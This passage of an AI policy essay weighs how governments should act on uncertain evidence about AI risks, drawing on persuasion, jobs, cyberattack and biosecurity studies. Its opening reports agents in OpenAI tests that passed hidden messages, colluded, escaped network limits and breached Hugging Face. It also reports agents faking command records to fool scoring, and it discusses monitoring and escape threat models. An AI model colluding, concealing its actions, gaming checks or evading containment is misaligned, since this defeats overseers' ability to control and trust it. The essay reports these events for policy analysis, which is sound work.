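It also supports the view that institutions may not act on warnings. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were communicating this way, but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these signs, and OpenAI conceded that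 it should have responded earlier to some of them.

OpenAI had more information than any government is likely to have about such a case, and full authority to stop the tests. Part of the problem was that the people who led the response in July were not the people who saw the messages, and did not realise what the messages meant. A government that relied on the company to report warning signs would have learned of them even later.

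The central claim of the no-second-try argument remains untested, because no agent had a realistic chance of taking control of anything larger than a few computer networks. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

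METR also found signs of concealment. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These were small tests and fairly easy to spot, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. But the same methods would alter the records that a human investigator reads, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden examples.

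Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were trying to steal answers. Instead, she found a large group working together on long-term projects, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover.

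Her "more than halfway" is an impression of how far the behaviour had moved, not a measurement or the probability of a takeover. She predicts, more specifically, that within six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She also warns that later groups of agents might cover their tracks better, so the next warning might not be as clear.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

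The test environment lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses with customers. OpenAI had switched some off to measure the models' full hacking ability, and its chain-of-thought monitoring didn't cover these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

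Both results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, and METR didn't check them. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring system knowing what the agents had done, so the system may work less well against behaviour nobody has seen before. A hundredfold reduction can still leave many failures if the model is used often enough.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also isolated its test environments more strongly and begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. It paused part of its training while it made changes, and described the cost as significant.

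Yudkowsky and Soares complained in 2025 that AI companies don't investigate failures as thoroughly as aviation authorities investigate crashes. They contrasted the companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the fatal Apollo 1 fire to particular materials and parts, and then redesigned the spacecraft. The July investigations came closer to that standard. Investigators reconstructed the agents' actions almost hour by hour and identified several likely contributing causes, such as training that had rewarded earlier cheating. But they couldn't locate the fault inside the model, so OpenAI had to infer which training changes would help.

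### Other breaches and a release that OpenAI shelved

Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. This makes it less likely that the Hugging Face attack had a cause specific to one company or model. But the two cases don't independently confirm the same fault, because a model can attack real systems without trying to escape if a test is wrongly connected to them. Anthropic's cases may therefore be better evidence of how companies run tests than of models' goals. In August, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

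New safeguards at OpenAI didn't prevent another failure to keep an agent off the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause. The incident was much smaller than the one in July, and the company caught it sooner, as a gradualist would hope.

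Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision shows that a company will sometimes shelve a launch because of a test result, before an accident happens outside the laboratory.

Shelving the model can't show whether the tests were right. The model might have caused serious harm or none, but because OpenAI didn't release it, nobody will find out from customers' experience. Officials judging whether OpenAI was too cautious, or only just cautious enough, have nothing like a drug trial's comparison group.

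## For which AI risks does the comparison work best?

Some research on AI risk has a comparison group, unlike OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025 and 2026, researchers randomly assigned people to discuss politics with either an AI model or a human persuader, in some cases a champion debater, and measured how much each changed their minds. The four differences from pandemic research matter much less for a study like this than for a claim that a model might escape human control.

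Persuasion and jobs come closest to the pandemic, and loss of control is furthest from it:

| Risk | Who produces the evidence? | Can anyone observe outcomes? | How fast do findings age? | Can a test come before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Universities and a government institute, using several companies' models | Yes, in randomised experiments | Slowly, if read as a minimum | Yes, for most uses |
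| Jobs | Universities, statistical agencies, a payroll company | Yes, but researchers dispute the cause | Slowly, though the data arrive late | No, but losses build up gradually |
| Cyberattack | Companies and government institutes | Partly; agencies count attacks but often can't tell what AI contributed | Within months | Often, in a simulation |
| Biological misuse | Mostly companies, with few outside trials | Only on harmless substitute tasks | Within months, for reassuring results | Partly |
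| Loss of human control | Mostly companies and the outsiders they admit | Only small incidents and staged tests | Unpredictably | Perhaps not for the decisive question |

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. The researchers registered the plan for each experiment before collecting data. AISI funded the work, and the models came from four companies, so no single developer controlled the tests.

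In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched each of them with a persuader, either an AI model or a person, and they were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again.

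The researchers sought strong human opponents. Besides 132 ordinary people, they recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and the 87 best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

Compared with the control conversation, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the tournament's best by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

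The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and messages of about 50 words. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. The more claims a persuader made, the more opinion moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. That finding is more useful to an official than a score because it suggests a remedy to try, such as limiting how much an automated account can write.

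In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The headline claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is better established, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

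These experiments have much of what made RECOVERY informative: random assignment, a plan fixed in advance and, in the last one, an outcome measured in real money. They also have a weakness familiar from pandemic preprints, since an official who read only the first version, posted in June 2026, would have missed how quickly the effects fade. The researchers surveyed the participants again in September. Among people who answered questions about the policies again, most of them about ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither had a detectable effect.

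If a campaign got 5% of voters into a conversation like this, the average opinion across the whole electorate would move by about 0.6 points at once but, going by the follow-up, by only about 0.1 points some months later. Even these estimates may be too high, because the participants were paid volunteers, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger. But at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

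Newer models will probably persuade at least as well as the ones tested, so the main finding should hold as a minimum. The reassuring result, that debaters can match an AI limited to human speed, is the most likely to go out of date.

### Jobs

Employment researchers hardly need the AI companies, because employers keep payroll records and government agencies survey households every month, regardless of which AI models are on sale.

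The best-known study is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, who used records from the payroll company ADP. In the first version, from August 2025, they looked at workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Since late 2022, employment in this group had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

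A relative fall of 13% can occur even if fewer than 13% of the jobs disappeared. If a firm's young staff in exposed jobs went from 100 to 94 while its young staff in other jobs went from 100 to 108, the first group would be 13% smaller than if it had grown as fast as the second (94 ÷ 108 = 0.87). Comparing workers inside the same firm removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm, such as a drop in sales, but not the effect of something that affects the exposed occupations in particular.

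Critics of the study plausibly argue that employers might have taken on fewer junior programmers even without AI, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The decline also began at about the time ChatGPT appeared, before most employers could have reorganised around it. The Stanford researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated their analysis without technology firms or computing jobs, which weakens the critics' explanation. Their update of August 2026 put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, though it found no widespread displacement. A hiring boom that ended in 2022 less convincingly explains a gap that remains four years later, but the update doesn't settle the cause.

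Household survey data showed less disruption. In 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues, at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, used the US government's monthly survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. It had changed only a little faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread, and the change had started before the release. This is compatible with the Stanford result. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall among them would remove about 0.26% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in a measure of the whole economy.

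Also in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no effect of AI chatbots on either and could rule out average changes of more than 1%. But records of people in work are poorly suited to finding graduates whom nobody hired, the group the Stanford study is about.

This dispute is much more like the pandemic's arguments over masks and schools than like a drug trial. In those arguments, everyone could see the cases but disagreed about why they rose or fell. Employment data also can't provide a warning before anyone is hurt, because a job loss is recorded only after it happens. But the losses come gradually, so governments can learn from the early ones and retrain or support people while the numbers are fairly small.

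### Cyberattack

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, tests models before harm occurs. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI also counted partial progress, which is more informative than the number of complete successes alone. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

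The simulation only roughly resembles a real network. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. As AISI acknowledges, the simulation also has no defensive software, no security staff and no penalty for setting off an alarm. These omissions matter more the longer the attack is. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, a model that always succeeded against the undefended network would get through only 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 10% per step, that would fall to about 3%. Nobody has measured the true figure, and a good security team would not have the same chance at every step.

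AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

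Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest, at the 95% confidence level, that the model's true success rate against this one network is at least 78%. More runs would make that estimate more precise, but AISI would need to test the model on many different networks to learn what share of company networks the model would compromise.

Some features made Zero Energy easier than a real target. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), its machines had automated protection but nobody responded to alerts, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. The models also ran without the safeguards that public users face. Zero Energy was harder than a real target in other ways, because it had no careless employees to trick and none of the forgotten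 old equipment that real attackers look for. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the network's design, thinks it may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh concluded that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

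Officials have some data on the outcomes of past cyberattacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. These totals cover attacks of every kind, so officials can't tell from them how many depended on AI. Hospitals could test patients for the virus, whereas investigators may find no evidence of whether an intruder used a model.

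The NCSC has also recorded intrusions since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous AI tools and disrupted the victims' work. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes tools that used simple methods, looking for systems exposed to the internet and trying weak passwords. If that account is right, the easy simulation may be a better guide to current harm than the hard one, since these victims were also weakly defended.

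Findings about hacking age quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Haigh now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. But defenders can also treat a test of a restricted model as a forecast of what criminals will soon be able to run without safeguards. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the frontier, and he expects them to reach similar hacking skills during 2027.

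### Biological misuse and loss of control

The laboratory trial with beginners showed that a randomised test of biological misuse is possible, at least with harmless tasks and models that soon go out of date. Most other evidence comes from company tests and expert opinion. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report in which biosecurity specialists differed widely about how much danger AI adds. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. The companies had no record of harm like the one economists have for jobs.

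Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to stop such trials going out of date. Researchers would fit an equation that predicts uplift from a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight the researchers estimate for that benchmark. With this equation, they could calculate a new model's likely uplift within days of its release and use the slow human trials only for spot checks. But estimating the weights takes many trials on many models. With one good biology trial, many different equations would fit the data perfectly, and they could give very different predictions for the next model.

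The comparison with the pandemic is weakest for loss of control, because all four differences apply. Incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face are real outcomes, but far smaller than the event people fear.

### Do the easier cases help with the harder ones?

A sceptic could say that the comparison works only where it is least needed. Researchers can study donations of up to £1 because no serious harm follows if the AI succeeds, but they can't randomly assign people to start an epidemic. Vaccaro and colleagues lend this objection some support by arguing that results on ordinary tasks don't readily carry over to malicious ones, because attackers hide what they are doing and look for flaws in a system, and because the concern is the most determined user, not the average one.

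Persuasion research suggests that a measure that predicts changes in people's opinions may not predict what they do. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, which is far better than most surrogate measures in AI safety. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act politically. A harmless laboratory task is further removed from a biological attack than a change of opinion is from signing a petition, so a score on that task is an even less certain guide to the real risk.

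Although the numbers therefore don't transfer, the methods can, and the biology trial already shared the basic design of the persuasion experiments. Institutions can transfer too. AISI tested the Astra models with their hacking safeguards off, and a proper test of biological help needs the same kind of access. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that government institutes host a confidential register, where independent reviewers would examine plans for sensitive studies before they began. It would be something like the public register for drug trials, but would not publish dangerous methods.

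Hacking and persuasion, which are easier risks to study, also contribute to the gravest risk, that a model escapes human control. A model that tried to escape would probably have to break into computers or talk people into helping it, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could try to sway the people who audit it. If tests had shown that leading models were poor at hacking and persuasion, officials would have had some reassurance whatever the models' aims were. The results of 2026 removed much of that reassurance. Neither those results nor better experiments on people can show whether any model would try to escape.

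By working on the easier risks, evaluators can also find out how wrong their expectations were. AISI underestimated the models that solved Zero Energy, while the biology researchers expected far more beginners with AI to succeed than did. An official who concluded from the first case that AI generally does better than experts expect would have been badly wrong about the second.

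## How much evidence should governments wait for?

Expert forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions, so an official might reasonably want firmer evidence before imposing a rule. But firm evidence takes time to collect, and the models change in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report 2026. A government that acts too early may introduce ineffective or harmful measures and then struggle to remove them, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

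Early measures can go wrong. A legal threshold set a few years ago for the computing power used to train a model may miss some very capable models and burden weaker ones, because developers now get much of their improvement after the initial training. Waiting is riskiest when nobody can reverse the result. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, even if strong evidence of danger arrives a month later. An earlier edition of the safety report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that waiting could even "make mitigation impossible" if AI's capabilities jumped suddenly.

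Not every AI harm poses this dilemma. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature. The main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. More research would help, but governments have little reason to wait for it.

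For the less certain risks, the four differences from pandemic research make a single finding less trustworthy, but they also make waiting less likely to produce better evidence. A company's stake in how its model is judged is a reason to doubt its system card, but if the company controls who else can test the model, a better source may never appear. Test scores are a weak guide to harm, but for a biological attack, the missing data on outcomes would come from the attack itself. A result about an old model may not hold for the new one, and the model will be even older by the time a journal publishes the result. If no safe test can settle a question, officials shouldn't treat today's results as proof, but they also can't reasonably demand proof before acting.

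### Whom does a high standard of proof protect?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models. He wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the veto as one of several examples of a demand for evidence that sounds neutral but can make the evidence harder to get.

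"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that the existing evidence is a biased sample of what researchers could know. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly prejudiced statements than about its subtler associations.

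A record without accidents can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have often called for more research as a way to delay regulation. They print three similar-sounding statements without attribution and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress writing about AI in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

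But similar wording doesn't show that the statement about AI is wrong. By 1965 researchers had followed large groups of smokers and counted their deaths, but nobody has a comparable record for the most serious AI risks. The historical examples are also a selected sample, because historians write far more books about delays that proved disastrous than about feared harms that never came.

The remedy Casper and colleagues propose is more persuasive than the history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those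 rules produce evidence.

Their 15 proposals include government AI institutes, a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most require companies to keep written records. Lawyers often advise companies not to mention dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may later obtain the emails and use them in court. A company that must keep records can't follow this advice as easily.

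Critics could object that the paperwork would be a burden, or that it would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. If the new information persuaded legislators to go further, they would be responding to evidence, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy want. This answers the objection about stricter laws well, but the burden remains a problem for smaller companies that have made no such promises.

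A bigger weakness is that reporting rules don't prevent harm while the evidence accumulates. OpenAI's staff had seen its agents' messages weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but this was not enough to prevent it.

Casper and colleagues sharply criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. They report that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, including Meta. A later note on the article acknowledged unlisted affiliations for several authors without naming the companies. Readers needed to know about these ties, although a conflict of interest doesn't make the proposed standard wrong.

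The 2024 article set four milestones, which Casper and colleagues consider too vague. One was to study marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. This is the right quantity to measure, but an official who acted only on statistically significant evidence of it could have missed a real danger, because the biology trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably.

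Another milestone was a blueprint that matched policy responses to different conditions. It seems more useful than critics think, because it would commit officials in advance to a definition of a serious warning.

By 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts should prompt policymakers to generate it faster. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions, and Casper and Bommasani both helped write the International AI Safety Report 2026. Newsom also took a middle course in September 2025 by signing SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and so counts as process regulation. The remaining dispute is over which measures are too costly or too hard to reverse to adopt without strong evidence.

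US federal agencies now have a stricter formal standard for evidence. According to Tran and colleagues, a 2021 Biden administration memorandum told agencies to use the best available science. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2025, and an executive order now directs agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. Applied literally, this standard would exclude much of what system cards contain, because outsiders often can't repeat the tests. It would exclude companies' warnings as well as their reassurances, although the warnings usually deserve more trust.

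### Acting on a probability that nobody can check

Even with good reporting rules, governments would have to make decisions about disasters that have never happened. Some people want them to rely on forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates have no adequate basis. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can use physics and the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no reliable theory of it, so forecasters have to guess.

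Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with training and strong records in forecasting, was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

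A forecaster's record on ordinary questions can't show whether that person exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to establish which was better.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the limits. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk.

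A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to be helpful if the risk is high. The comment is a strong reply to the essay's recommendations, but it doesn't answer the essay's political argument about who owes whom a justification.

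Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities. She discloses that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting website. She points out that "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one, and that numbers let people see how new evidence should change their views.

In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Hickman's mistake still supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

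Hickman also says that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 70% about two weeks before it happened, when some commentators were still ruling it out. This is weaker support because it is a single successful forecast, on a question that was resolved within weeks. Estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to justify severe restrictions on their own, and are more useful for identifying which assumptions a decision depends on.

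### What waiting costs

The timing of evidence can matter as much as its strength. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would completely prevent a harm of $100 million, and the harm has a 2% chance of being real. Never acting has an expected cost of $2 million (2% of $100 million), twice the cost of acting now.

Officials could instead wait for a study that will settle whether the harm is real. If it is real, there is a chance q that it happens before the study is finished. If the study comes first, officials pay for the precaution only if they need it. The expected cost of waiting is:

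0.02 × [100q + (1 − q)] = 0.02 + 1.98q

If the study is certain to come first, q is 0 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.02, compared with 1 for acting now. If q is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 1.01, slightly more than from acting now. Waiting is the better choice only if q is below about 0.49.

More generally, let p be the chance that the harm is real, C the cost of the precaution and H the size of the harm. Acting now is better when:

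q > C(1 − p) ÷ [p(H − C)]

| Chance that the harm is real | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | Never |
| 2% | 49% |
| 3% | 33% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 12% | 7% |

This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If the tournament's estimates applied to this invented harm, an official who believed the superforecasters' 0.38% would always wait, and one who believed the experts' upper figure of 12% would nearly always act. Making the harm larger doesn't solve the problem. With a harm of 10,000, even 0.38% would justify acting once q passed about 3%, and with a large enough harm almost any precaution would seem worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss is infinite.

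Disagreement about the probability matters less when the precaution costs little. If the precaution cost 0.1 and the harm were still 100, an official who believed the 0.38% figure should act once q passed about 26%.

The model assumes the precaution works. At a 2% risk, a precaution that prevented less than half the harm would cost more than it saved, whatever the value of q. The model also assumes the study will settle the matter. If it never does and officials keep waiting, they have in effect chosen never to act, at an expected cost of 2. There may be no study that could settle whether a powerful AI system would escape human control.

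Officials can also change the odds. Suppose a reporting rule adds a loss of 0.05 but speeds up the research enough to cut q from 0.5 to 0.25. The total loss from waiting is then about 0.57, which is lower than the loss from either acting now or waiting without the rule. This is the strongest argument for the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose, but it depends on the rules speeding up the research.

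A temporary precaution can be better still. Suppose a full precaution lasts ten years and the study takes one year. Taking the precaution for that year imposes a tenth of the full burden, and officials continue it only if the study confirms the harm. This is better than waiting if q is above about 5%, provided officials lift the precaution when the study finds no danger.

The pandemic differed from this model because the harm came week by week. If a harm of 100 were spread evenly over 50 weeks and the risk were real, waiting four weeks for a study would allow 8 units of harm, and officials could still prevent the other 92. At a 2% risk, the expected harm from waiting would be 0.16. In spring 2020 the early weeks mattered more than this suggests, because cases were doubling within days. Officials also knew by then that the danger was real, and mostly needed evidence about which measures worked.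 For the gravest AI risks, they are unsure both whether the danger is real and which measures would work.

For some AI harms, governments could create conditions more like those of the pandemic. Casper and Mindermann call for trials of AI's effects on mental health with a cautious, gradual rollout, "as in clinical trials". A company could offer a new companion chatbot to a few thousand people, compare them with people who didn't have it, and expand only if the users were doing well. This wouldn't work for a harm that a single user could cause on the first day.

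### Labels for unreviewed evidence

The simplest practice adopted during the pandemic was labeling unreviewed papers. Suh and colleagues recommend clearer labels for preprints in AI policy too, but the word "preprint" does little to warn readers of AI research, and it wouldn't cover system cards. A more useful label would list the authors' employers and funders, the exact model version and harness, what access the testers had, and whether anyone without a stake in the result had repeated it.

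The International AI Safety Report already has a simple version of this. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors worked for one. The asterisk also appears in the text, next to the claim.

The share of references with an asterisk depends heavily on the subject. In a table of example AI systems near the start of the report, 31 of the 39 references have one, mostly because the companies that built the systems also described them. In the explanation of deep learning that follows, only two of the nine references do. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole report.

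The marking also seems to contain mistakes. The papers on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, and PaLM-E, a robotics model, have no asterisk, although nearly all their authors worked for Google or its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

The bigger problem is that a paper by two company researchers and three academics doesn't get an asterisk, and neither does academic work that a company paid for. Most language research papers with company authors are collaborations, so the asterisk could miss many papers. Readers can safely treat an asterisk as a sign of a possible stake, but they can't assume that a paper without one is independent. The asterisk also doesn't show whether the company was praising its own product, warning about it or studying someone else's.

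### Keeping reviews up to date

Continually updated reviews are even more useful for AI than they were for COVID-19, because findings about AI go out of date faster. The International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026, and the second edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

The report's reassurances are the part most likely to mislead. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. That conclusion may still be right, but officials need to know that it predates Mythos Preview's simulated network attacks and the breach of Hugging Face.

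A yearly report could continue to assess the whole field while a small team keeps checking the report's most reassuring claims. The team would need software alerts like those COVID-NMA used for drug trials, but the alerts would have to cover new models, checkpoints and harnesses as well as new versions of papers. When a claim changes, the team should also check whether anyone has used the old version to justify a decision, since the US agencies often failed to update their guidance when a preprint changed.

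Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* urges policymakers to help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. This would give officials a clearer starting point, but an early consensus could hide a good minority argument. Publishing the range of views, with the reasons for each, would reduce that risk.

### Repeating a test before relying on it

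A second team with the right access can quickly repeat many AI tests to see whether the results hold. It should also use a different harness and put more effort into elicitation, so that it doesn't just reproduce the first team's mistakes.

A single credible warning is enough for governments to take a temporary step that imposes little burden. They should want replication before they impose a permanent restriction or remove a safeguard based on a company's reassurance. A model's developer can help by quickly giving the team repeating the study access to the model, and officials can reasonably keep the safeguard in place until it does.

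### Expiry dates and triggers

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties, monitor the results and revise their rules. Busy officials are most likely to skip the last step, so it helps to set a date for it in advance. England's first lockdown regulations, in March 2020, required ministers to review the restrictions at least every 21 days and were set to expire after six months.

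Anyone who benefits when an AI rule expires has a reason to stall, so expiry dates need careful design. If a safeguard ended automatically unless officials proved a danger, a developer could refuse them access and wait. It would be better for a developer's evidence of safety to expire, and for new evidence to be required, whenever the developer released a substantially different version of its system. Emergency restrictions on what the public may do, however, should follow the lockdown model and end unless officials can justify renewing them.

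A trigger sets off a response when a specified event happens, rather than on a fixed date. The thresholds in companies' safety policies work this way, and twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Because the companies set those thresholds and decide when they have been met, governments would do better to use events that outsiders can observe, such as the first open-weight model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks.

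Even a clear trigger may measure the wrong thing, as the biology trial showed for written tests. The first response should therefore be limited, such as an independent evaluation, and any stricter measures should depend on what it finds. Officials also need to decide in advance what happens if the evaluators can't reach a conclusion. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they are still in doubt. This is a useful model for governments. They would need weeks instead of minutes, but they could also put the burden of proof on the developer, since the developer has most of the evidence.
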